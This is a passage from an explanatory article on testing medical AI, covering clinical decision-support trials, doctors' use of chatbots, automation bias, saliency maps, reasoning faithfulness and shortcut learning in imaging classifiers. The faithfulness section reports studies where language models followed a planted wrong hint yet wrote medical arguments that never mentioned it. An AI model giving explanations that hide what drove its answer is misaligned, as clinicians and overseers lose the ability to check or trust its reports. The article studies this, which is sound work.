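By this standard, more than half of the notes written without the tool contained a treatment error. Yet when Penda later phoned patients, 4.3% of those treated without the tool and 3.8% of those treated with it were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the errors evidently did not stop patients from recovering.

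Some of the researchers work for Penda and others for OpenAI. The effect on errors grew after Penda began actively encouraging officers to use the tool, so the study measured the combined effect of the software and the encouragement.

### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a cluster-randomised trial of AI Consult. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers, and each patient's group depended on which officer they saw. If patients had been randomised instead, each officer would have had to switch between working with and without the tool, and its earlier advice could have influenced how they treated patients without it.

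The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned on days 3 and 14, and family physicians then decided which of the reported events counted. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which group a patient was in. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients, and the main analysis included 9,347.

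| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Patients who died or went into hospital | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

The raw failure rate was slightly lower without the tool, but the adjusted odds ratio favoured the tool (0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The two results can differ because patients in the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Kawangware clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and 24 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, a group with more patients from those clinics will have more failures whether or not the tool works. The adjusted analysis allows for differences between clinics. An invented example with two clinics shows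 the effect:

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 18 of 2,250 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Clinic B | 70 of 1,750 (4.0%) | 50 of 1,000 (5.0%) |
| Both clinics | 88 of 4,000 (2.2%) | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) |

The tool reduces failures by a fifth at each clinic, but the combined rate is higher with the tool because more of its patients attended Clinic B, where failures are more common. The real analysis also allowed for differences between individual officers, so differences between the clinics may not explain the whole reversal.

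The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but this is weaker support than it sounds because the statistical method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average. The overall result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. A large benefit or a large rise in failures is therefore unlikely, but the trial cannot distinguish a modest benefit from none.

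Some features of the trial could have hidden a benefit. Officers in the two groups worked in the same clinics and could share what they had learned, and a software error briefly gave some of the control group access to the tool. The researchers also lost contact with 61 patients in the tool group and 29 in the control group. Because there were few failures in the trial, even these small losses could have affected the result.

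### Better notes without better outcomes

A panel of family physicians rated the notes from 2,000 of the visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis, 1.71 times for the treatment plan and 1.68 times for completeness. All three differences were statistically significant.

Note quality is a surrogate outcome, like the detection rates in imaging trials, and here the tool could improve it directly. Officers could copy the model's suggestions into the record, so the panel may sometimes have been grading GPT-4o's wording. The alerts also prompted officers to record missing details, such as vital signs. A fuller note may mean the officer examined the patient more thoroughly, or only that they wrote down more of what they had done.

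The trial found no clear improvement in the decisions it checked. Among patients with a fever, 76% received antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it. The odds ratio for correct antibiotic use was 0.86, but the confidence interval was wide (0.48 to 1.55) because only 315 patients had a fever. Officers were also no more likely to diagnose high blood pressure in adults or malnutrition in young children when they had the tool.

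An improvement in care may not change patients' outcomes. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many illnesses seen in primary care get better without much treatment. A patient given an unnecessary antibiotic for a cold, for example, will usually recover anyway. At Penda, automatic reminders and other efforts to improve quality had also already raised adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90%, which left less for the new tool to correct.

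Other benefits take longer than 14 days to appear. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, described one case in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*. She thought a four-month-old boy had a cold until a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. If she had missed the defect, the boy might well have gone 14 days without a recorded treatment failure.

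The tool cost about four cents per patient to run, and antibiotic spending was 15 cents per patient lower with it. The researchers chose the spending comparison after the trial, and it leaves out the cost of installing and maintaining the software.

More recent work has also relied on surrogate outcomes. Yesil (2026) reports in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* that AI-generated summaries drafted from health records were better than those written by rushed doctors. Xi (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence-generated pre-visit summaries improved communication outcomes in neurosurgical consultations* that patients who received plain-language summaries beforehand rated their consultations more highly. Clearer documents and conversations are useful in themselves, but these results do not show that patients' health improved.

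### Why the next trial might need 139,000 patients

Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Halving failures is a lot to expect from a tool that advises clinicians who were already treating most patients successfully. Bilal Mateen, another of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

The required number depends on how common the outcome is and how much it changes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from rate p₁ to rate p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about:

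n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Because the difference is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of patients. Patients who see the same officer also tend to have similar results, so each one adds less information. The researchers allowed for this by multiplying the total by 1.5. The table applies the same multiplier to other possible targets:

| Outcome | Without the tool | With the tool | Patients needed in total |
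|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 2.0% | 1.0% | 7,000 |
| Treatment failure | 2.0% | 1.5% | 32,000 |
| Treatment failure | 2.0% | 1.8% | 219,000 |
| Hospital admission or death | 0.4% | 0.3% | 164,000 |

Agweyu and colleagues similarly report that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as hospital admission and death. They considered extending the trial but decided against it because of the cost and effort.

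A trial in higher-risk patients would need far fewer people. If 20% of patients had a bad outcome and the tool reduced this to 15%, the same calculation gives about 2,700 patients. However, the result would apply only to similarly high-risk patients, and most primary care patients are less ill.

### A thousand red alerts

The physician panel also reviewed 1,000 of the model's red alerts from the trial:

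| Panel's rating of the advice | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 |
| Neutral | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 11 |

About 92% of the advice was safe and appropriate, and about 4% was unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered 716 of these decisions unjustified. It rated 82 alerts neutral or worse, so at least 634 of the unjustified decisions concerned good advice. Officers' failure to act on good advice may therefore have limited the tool's effect more than bad advice did.

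The review covered only cases in which the model had raised a red alert, so it did not measure how often the model showed green when the officer was making a serious mistake. It gives something like a positive predictive value, but not the sensitivity.

### Doctors with a chatbot

AI Consult offers advice unprompted, but doctors using an ordinary chatbot have to decide what to ask. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources, and the rest could not use GPT-4. For each case, doctors listed possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in.

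The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was two percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). When the researchers gave the cases to GPT-4 themselves, its median score was 92%. This figure comes from only three attempts at the six cases, and the confidence interval for the difference between the model and the control group is 2 to 30 points.

A later trial in Pakistan had a very different result. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that doctors scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without one. The model alone scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the doctors who used it. The paper concludes that training in using language models is critical, but doctors in both groups had received this training, so the trial tested only the effect of access to the model. The control group's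 low score also left much more room for improvement than there was in the American trial.

The ALLIANCE trial tested Prof. Valmed, a language model that retrieves medical information before answering and is certified for medical use in the European Union. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), which summarises the preprint, 82 doctors in Germany and Norway each worked through three cases of rare rheumatic disease. Only about a quarter were rheumatologists. The trial's registration, *Evaluation of a retrieval augmented large language model as a diagnostic copilot*, allowed the control group to use any resource except a language model.

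Doctors in both groups gave a diagnosis before and after consulting their resources. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) gives the results:

| | With Prof. Valmed | With usual resources |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before consulting resources | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| Correct afterwards | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

Doctors assigned to Prof. Valmed were right 22% of the time before using it and 33% afterwards. The control group improved just as much, although it took more than twice as long. Without a control group, Prof. Valmed would have appeared to raise accuracy by 11 percentage points. Doctors in both groups were more confident than their accuracy justified, and confidence did not differ significantly between the groups. Average confidence among those assigned to Prof. Valmed was 39% before they used it and 57% afterwards.

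Prof. Valmed alone was also right 33.3% of the time. With only three cases, a model could get this score by always solving one and never solving the other two, so the figure is a poor estimate of its accuracy across rheumatology.

In an earlier trial by members of the same group, *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2025), medical students with a language model were more accurate than both the control group and the model alone. They also averaged 505 seconds per case, compared with 287 for the control group.

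### Members of the public judging symptoms

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any other source they would normally use, such as a search engine. Each participant read a description of a medical problem, such as a student's sudden severe headache, and imagined having it at home. They then chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered.

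When given the full descriptions, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. Participants who used the models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which implies a rate of just under half. Participants chose the right course of action about 43% of the time, with no significant difference between the groups.

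The participants were not ill. People with real symptoms might describe them better or try harder, but they might also be frightened or in pain, and they might not notice details that the written descriptions gave the participants.

### Why accuracy was lost in use

The table compares people's results with those of the models alone. The trials used different cases and scoring methods, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

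| Trial and measure | Model | People without it | People with it | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American doctors, reasoning score | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Trained doctors in Pakistan, reasoning score | Not named in the abstract | 42.6% | 71.4% | About 83% |
| ALLIANCE, correct first diagnosis | Prof. Valmed | 35.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| UK public, relevant condition named | GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ | Just under half | Under 34.5% | 94.9% |

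Bean and colleagues examined the conversations to find out where accuracy was lost. The models named a relevant condition in about 69% of the conversations, compared with 94.9% when they had the full description. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 users left out important information in their first message, and only seven of these mentioned more symptoms later. Small differences in wording also changed the models' advice. Two users described a brain haemorrhage in very similar terms, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

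Accuracy fell even more between the conversation and the participant's final answer. About 69% of conversations named a relevant condition, but less than 34.5% of final answers did. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of these were right. Participants had little ability to pick out the right ones, since the share that were right rose only to 39% in their final answers.

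The American doctors had the full text of each case, so missing information is less likely to explain their results. Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have written poor prompts. The researchers had refined their own prompt over several attempts, whereas 29 of the 50 doctors used chatbots less than once a month or never. The doctors may also have read good advice and rejected it, as many of Penda's officers did, but the trial cannot distinguish between these explanations.

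Common ways of testing chatbots without people did not reveal the problem. Bean and colleagues gave the models exam questions on the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on a topic where its users scored below 20%. When they replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and did poorly on different scenarios from real people.

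The models in these trials are older than the best ones available now. Bean and colleagues think newer models will do better on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether the people using them will get better results. More medical knowledge would add little in their experiment, since the models on their own already named a relevant condition in 95% of cases. A newer model could still help by prompting users for symptoms they left out or explaining more clearly which condition is most likely.

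### Doctors given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan that tested whether doctors ignore bad advice, as might be expected if they often ignore good advice. The 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate a model's answers critically. Each received six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice for three of the cases.

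Reasoning scores averaged 84.9% in the group given only correct advice and 73.3% in the group given erroneous advice on three of the six cases. Both groups received correct advice on the other three, so if they scored equally on those, the errors lowered scores on the affected cases by about 23 percentage points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted the advice.

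Every doctor in the trial had access to AI advice, so the results do not show whether wrong advice is worse than no advice. Errors also occurred in half of the cases, whereas the Kenyan panel considered only 4% of red alerts unsafe or inappropriate. However, doctors may check advice less carefully when errors are rare.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* later tested a way to reduce the harm, using ChatGPT-5.1. In this trial, 72 trained doctors received advice that again contained deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on three other language models' ratings of the advice. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The warnings may work less well in practice, because other models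 might detect errors that researchers inserted more easily than natural errors that they would have made themselves.

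## Heatmaps, written explanations and internal features

Doctors might find it easier to reject a model's bad advice if they could see how it reached its answer. Many image classifiers produce a heatmap that marks parts of the picture, and language models can write out their reasoning. Researchers can also examine the numbers inside a network. These explanations can all look convincing without matching what determined the answer, so they need testing too.

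### How heatmaps work

A saliency map is a heatmap of the parts of an image that supposedly affected a classifier's score most. The simplest kind uses the gradient ∂S/∂x, the rate at which the score S changes as each pixel in the image x changes. For example, a program calculates how much the score for "collapsed lung" would rise or fall if each pixel became slightly brighter, then highlights the pixels with the largest effects.

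Grad-CAM, a popular alternative, works on a coarser grid. The late layers of an image network contain many small maps, each showing where a certain pattern appears. Grad-CAM uses gradients to estimate how much each pattern contributes to the score, then adds the maps together, weighted by those estimates. The result is usually a soft patch of colour over part of the image.

A bright region on a heatmap does not prove that the classifier relies on what a doctor sees there. A bright patch over the top of the lung could mean that the classifier responded to the edge of a collapsed lung, or to the chest drain that crosses the same area. Gradients measure only how the score responds to tiny changes in the image. If the score is already close to its maximum, a slight change to a region may barely affect it, so the region looks unimportant even if erasing it would change the answer. Some methods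 also produce nearly the same heatmap whatever the classifier has learned.

### The randomisation test

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised a way to detect this last problem. Their main test destroys what a network has learned and checks whether the map changes:

1. Train a network and compute the saliency map for an image.
2. Replace the weights in the network's last layer with random numbers, and compute the map again.
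3. Do the same to the layer before it, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

A random network knows nothing about the task. If its map still resembles the original, the map cannot explain what the trained network learned.

In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels. This network did no better than chance on new images, so a useful method should produce different maps for it than for a network trained on the correct labels.

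Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backprop, which discards negative values while calculating the gradient, failed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their maps hardly changed as the researchers randomized the network. For two other methods, the outline of a bird remained visible after several layers had been randomized, although the positive and negative values were scrambled. The researchers also ran an edge detector, which traces outlines without a trained model, and its pictures looked strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps. People may therefore trust a map because it outlines the right object, which an edge detector can also do.

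### Heatmaps on chest X-rays

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight saliency methods on X-rays of collapsed lungs and pneumonia. They compared each map with the area experts had marked as diseased. The score in the table is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high if a map highlights most of the diseased pixels and few others.

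| | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average disease location in other patients | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The third row is a fixed template that does not depend on the patient's X-ray. XRAI located disease best and was the only method significantly better than this template. But it failed the randomisation test on both sets of images, which means it was insensitive to what the network had learned.

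All eight methods failed at least one of the study's tests. Maps also differed between two separately trained copies of the same network. On the collapsed-lung images, the similarity between the copies' maps ranged from 0.18 to 0.64, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.98 for networks trained to locate the disease.

Guided Backprop passed the randomisation test in Arun and colleagues' study, although it had failed in the earlier one. They used a different standard, under which a method passed if randomising the network changed the map at least as much as switching to a different patient's X-ray typically did. Whether a method passes therefore depends on the network, the images and the required amount of change.

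Poor overlap between a heatmap and experts' markings can mean that the map is wrong or that the classifier is using the wrong cue. If a classifier relies on a chest drain, for example, an accurate map should highlight the drain, and it would then score badly for missing the diseased lung.

### Attention in newer models

Many newer image models are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches. Components called attention heads set how much weight each patch receives, and researchers often display these weights as a heatmap. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) examined all 144 heads in one model and found one that often focused on printed text in the corner of chest X-rays. In 123 of 200 images, that head gave the top left corner more than twice as much weight as the centre.

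When the researchers replaced the corner text with realistic background, the head's attention to the lungs rose by about half in those 123 images and hardly changed in the others. They then switched off the head in a version of the model trained to diagnose chest conditions. This changed the diagnosis in 4.9% of the images where the head had focused on the corner and 5.2% of the others. Switching off three suspicious heads together changed the diagnosis in 9.8% and 11.7% of the images, respectively.

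Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that removing three heads is not enough because other parts of the network also carry the information from the text. But the results are equally consistent with the simpler explanation that the model attends to the text without using it for diagnosis. They first found the head in a model that was trained on ordinary photographs and had never learned to link hospital text with disease. Erasing the text and checking whether the diagnosis changes would test more directly whether the model relies on it.

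Where a model's attention falls can still give a clue to whether its answers are stable. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) studied a language model that answers questions about X-rays and sometimes changes its answer when the question is reworded. In a sample of 200 cases, when the answer changed, 8.4% of the model's attention fell within the area radiologists had marked, compared with 14.2% when the answer stayed the same. The researchers caution that this is a correlation and that attention is an imperfect measure of what a model uses.

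### Correct answers with flawed reasoning

Written reasoning is easier to check than a heatmap because a doctor can read it and look for mistakes. Jin and colleagues checked the reasoning of GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model, on medical image challenges. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than a third of the model's correct answers in that study came with flawed reasoning. The flaw was most often in how the model interpreted the image.

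Baghbanzadeh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *OPENMEDREASON*, built a benchmark that scores reasoning separately from answers. For each of 1,500 questions, a language model made a checklist from a reference explanation based on published medical articles. The checklist covers what is visible in the image, general medical knowledge, and the steps that connect them to the answer. A model's reasoning earns credit for including these points and stating them correctly. The researchers then replaced every image with a blank one:

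| Model | Accuracy, real image | Accuracy, blank image | Reasoning score, real image | Reasoning score, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0% | 54.9% | 70.5 | 41.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67.7% | 50.4% | 70.9 | 44.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57.3% | 43.3% | 67.1 | 32.8 |
| OctoMed 7B | 51.2% | 38.6% | 59.8 | 33.2 |
| The researchers' own model | 78.5% | 58.9% | 77.8 | 54.3 |

Accuracy fell by about a quarter for every model, while the reasoning score fell by 30% to 51%. The models could still recall medical facts and pick up hints from the question, but their descriptions of the image and the reasoning steps based on it got much worse. A benchmark that counted only correct answers would have missed much of this decline.

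Guessing explains part of the gap because it can produce a correct answer but seldom a good explanation. If guessing alone scored 25%, Gemini 3 Flash would have lost 17 of its 47 percentage points above chance, or 36%, which is much closer to the 42% fall in its reasoning score.

### Whether the stated reasons drive the answer

A model's written reasoning may be medically sound and still have had no influence on its answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that determined the answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) argues that no checklist can establish faithfulness, because a checklist covers only what the model wrote. Testing faithfulness requires changing something and observing whether the answer changes.

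*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. For each step in its reasoning, the model had to quote the relevant words from the question. When the researchers deleted those words and asked again, the answer changed only about 10% of the time.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a similar test with six other models and 150 questions. Deleting a medical concept that the model had cited changed its answer 23.3% of the time, with a rate of 21% for correct answers and 40% for incorrect ones. Bolla and colleagues suggest that models may reach correct answers by shortcuts and then add plausible reasons.

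These deletion tests probably understate how much models use the reasons they cite. A doctor who used a fever, a cough and a shadow on the lung to diagnose pneumonia would probably give the same diagnosis if one of the three were missing. Correct answers may change less often after a deletion because the evidence for them is stronger. Random variation in a model's answers can make the tests overstate how much it uses those reasons. In Bolla and colleagues' study, models that gave less consistent answers to an unchanged question also tended to change their answers more after a deletion, so some of these changes may not be due to the missing concept.

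Tests with misleading hints give clearer evidence of unfaithful explanations. Afolabi and colleagues added a sentence to each question that named a wrong option as correct. ChatGPT chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of cases, but those from ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. A doctor reading ChatGPT's or Gemini's explanations would have seen medical arguments for an answer that usually came from the hint.

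Another approach is to edit the model's reasoning. Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, tested two medical models that answer questions about scans. They changed one detail in a model's reasoning, such as the side of the body or the presence of a mass, so that the reasoning implied a different answer. They presented the edited text as outside evidence in one version of the test, and in the other inserted it as the model's own reasoning and let the model continue from there.

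| Answers that followed the edit | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Edited text presented as evidence | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| Edited text inserted as the model's own reasoning | 73.5% | 61.6% |

LLaVA-Med's reasoning appears to have little influence on its answers when tested with the first method, but a large influence when tested with the second. Bhowal and colleagues consider the second a stronger test because the model cannot treat the text as someone else's claim. The second test shows that written reasoning can affect an answer, but not that the original reasoning included everything that mattered, because a model can follow its written steps and still leave out the hint that led to them.

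### Changing features inside the network

Researchers can also intervene on a network's internal calculations. At each layer, a language model represents a piece of text or an image as a list of numbers, often several thousand long. A single number can be hard to interpret, so researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each list as a combination of a few features from a large set. They give a feature a tentative name based on the inputs that activate it. They then set the feature to zero or amplify it, run the rest of the model as usual, and compare the output with the original.

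Sadanandan and Behzadan used this method to investigate why MedGemma 4B changed its answers when they reworded a question about a chest X-ray. They found a feature that was strongly active for formal questions such as "Is there evidence of X?" and weakly active for casual ones such as "Can you see X?". The model was more likely to answer "no" when the feature was active.

The researchers collected 158 pairs of questions that had the same meaning but that the model answered differently. Removing the feature's contribution to the difference reversed an average of 45% of the shift between "yes" and "no", and restored the original answer in 23 cases. The feature was therefore only one of the causes of the changes. In a larger test, switching it off for every question reduced the share of changed answers from 15.6% to 10.8% and accuracy from 78.2% to 76.9%. Switching off a random feature had no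 effect.

Rewriting every question in a standard form was simpler and worked almost as well. It reduced the share of changed answers to 12.4%, with a smaller loss of accuracy, and required no knowledge of the model's internal features. Combining the two methods reduced the share to 9.2%.

Internal features can also affect longer outputs. In *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026) switched off features one at a time in three models that write chest X-ray reports, to see whether the reports got better or worse. They then switched off the harmful features together and doubled the helpful ones. On new X-rays, a combined quality score rose from 31.5 to 33.2 for one model, from 33.3 to 35.7 for another and from 25.0 to 29.2 for the third. These gains are modest, and software scored the reports by comparing them with radiologists' versions. The helpful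 features were similar across the models, but the harmful ones differed, so developers would have to look for harmful features in each model separately.

An earlier study, *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025), had less success. The researchers extracted 16,384 features from MAIRA-2, another report-writing model, but only 288 (1.8%) had descriptions that reliably predicted when the feature would be active. Even a description that predicts when a feature is active may not predict what the feature does. When the researchers amplified some of the best-understood features, unintended changes were more common than intended ones. For example, amplifying a feature described as "immediate notification of findings by telephone" added a collapsed lung to one report.

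### Does the mechanism matter?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that rigorous testing matters more than explanation. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown that patients benefit. On this view, a hospital should ask for the same kind of evidence about a model. An unreliable explanation could do harm by making a wrong answer more persuasive.

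Muhumuza and Kalenzi take the opposing view. They describe a model trained at a large hospital, which stamps a code on every X-ray. The model might learn to use the code, pass every test there, and fail at a rural clinic whose scanner prints no code. A trial at the hospital could show a real benefit without revealing that the model would fail at the clinic.

The comparison with drugs is weaker here, because human biology varies much less between hospitals than scanners and printed codes do. But explanations have not yet been shown to give dependable warnings. Muhumuza and Kalenzi's experiment did not establish that the corner text affected any diagnosis. Zech and colleagues spotted the different X-ray machines at Mount Sinai by looking through the images, without tracing the network's internal workings.

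A hospital deciding whether to use a model under its present conditions can rely on a good local trial, even if nobody knows how the model works. But a hospital about to replace its scanners needs to predict how the model will perform afterwards, and the old trial may not help. It needs to know whether the model depends on something the new scanners will change, which it can test directly by altering that part of the image and running the model again. This does not require a complete account of the network.

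## Changing the image to see what a classifier relies on

Editing an image can reveal a shortcut that an ordinary accuracy test rewards, provided that the edit changes only what the researcher intended.

### How training produces a shortcut

Training adjusts a network to reduce its errors on the training images, and any cue that predicts the label can help reduce them. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) explains that when several cues are available, networks tend to rely on the ones that are easiest to learn. A watermark or a colour cast is often easier to learn than the appearance of diseased tissue.

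Suppose half of the patients in a dataset have fluid around the lungs. Of those with fluid, 95% are men, and of those without it, 95% are women. A classifier could ignore the lungs and label every man as ill:

| Test patients | Share labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Same pattern as in training | 95% |
| Fluid equally common in men and women | 50% |
| Pattern reversed | 5% |

Exceptions in the training data, such as women with fluid, may not prevent this, because a network can memorise a small number of them individually and still use the shortcut for everyone else. The shortcut raises scores on a test set from the same data, as the first row shows. A test set with the pattern reversed would expose it, but building one would require many unusual patients and someone who already suspects the cue.

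### The logic of an edit

An input intervention creates the unusual cases instead of collecting them:

1. Run the classifier on a real image, then again with only the suspected cue changed.
2. Make a control edit of similar size to the original image, changing something that should not matter.
3. Repeat this for many patients, and compare the effects of the two kinds of edit.

A test that covers a hospital's marker in an image needs a control that covers a random patch of the same size, because any edit can disturb a classifier, for example by leaving a sharp edge. If covering the marker changes the output no more than covering the random patch, the test gives no evidence that the classifier uses the marker.

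Researchers can make some changes without software. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) describes a test of a skin cancer classifier approved for sale in Europe. Researchers compared the classifier's output before and after marking the skin with surgical ink, and found that it relied partly on the ink. For most cues, researchers have to produce a counterfactual image, which is a real image edited either to differ in a chosen feature or to differ just enough to change the classifier's answer.

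### COVID-19 classifiers that could tell datasets apart

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported classifiers that detected the disease on chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many had taken positive images from one collection and negative images from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the diagnosis perfectly. In a 2021 study included in the dissertation, DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee reproduced this method to see what such classifiers learn.

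Their first dataset combined 112,120 negative X-rays from the NIH with 408 images from an online collection, about three quarters of them positive, which included many figures cropped from scientific papers. The second combined 96,270 negative and 1,596 positive images from a single region. They trained a network on each dataset and tested it on both:

| Training data | AUROC on new images from the same dataset | AUROC on the other dataset |
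|---|---|---|
| First dataset | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Second dataset | 0.995 | 0.70 |

On the other dataset, the first network lost about half of its advantage over guessing, which scores 0.5. Nine other network designs showed a similar loss. The gap remained when the researchers counted an external image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it. This makes it less likely that the gap arose because scientific papers tend to show obvious cases.

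To look for the cues responsible, the researchers used heatmaps and trained a pair of networks to make positive X-rays look negative and vice versa. The networks changed how cloudy the lungs looked, which is a real sign of the disease. They also changed the left and right markers and the brightness at the edges, which can reflect how the patient was positioned.

The researchers then tested two of these cues by cutting and pasting. The table converts the network's scores into probabilities of COVID-19:

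| Edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Positive image given the marker from a negative image | 99.995% | 98.7% |
| Negative image given the marker from a positive image | About 1 in a million | 50% |
| Negative image with the shoulders moved to the top corners | About 1 in 76,000 | 0.8% |

As a control, they swapped or moved 1,000 random patches of the same size. The reported p-values imply that at most four in 1,000 had as large an effect as the real edit. The same edits had similar effects in a random sample of other X-rays. The marker was evidently one cue among several, because the network still classified the positive image as positive after the swap.

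Removing one shortcut may therefore achieve little. The researchers cropped the images to their central 75% to remove the markers and retrained the network, but it did no better on external images. They suspect it relied on other cues instead, such as the size of the lungs in the frame. Better data helped more than cropping did. A network trained on positive and negative images from the same hospitals and period reached an external AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.70 for the network trained on the second dataset, despite using about one twentieth as many images.

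External validation exposes only shortcuts that stop working at the new site. In the first dataset, 26% of images in the collection with the positive cases were front-to-back views, against 40% of the negative images. In the second dataset the pattern was reversed, at 58% and 5%, so a network that had learned to use the view as a cue in one dataset would do worse on the other. But men were more likely to be positive in both datasets. Using sex as a cue would therefore still help a network on the external data, so even the external AUROC of 0.76 may overstate how well the network recognised the disease.

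The evidence that the networks used a patient's sex is weaker than the evidence about markers. The researchers showed that the same kind of network could learn to identify sex from an X-ray, and judged that their COVID-19 networks probably used it, but they did not change a patient's apparent sex in an X-ray and measure the effect.

### An audit of five skin cancer classifiers

Cutting and pasting suits a marker that sits in one place, but skin tone and texture extend across a photograph, and researchers may not know in advance which such features matter. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues therefore used generated images to search for cues that five classifiers relied on. Two came from smartphone apps, and three were academic or competition models. Their task was to distinguish melanoma, the deadliest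 common skin cancer, from harmless spots that resemble it.

For each classifier, the researchers trained a generator, a network that takes a photograph and a target score and produces an edited photograph. Training rewarded the generator for meeting three conditions:

- **Effect:** the classifier gives the edited photograph a score close to the target.
- **Realism:** a second network, the discriminator, cannot tell the edited photograph from a real one.
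- **Similarity:** running the edited photograph back through the generator approximately recovers the original.

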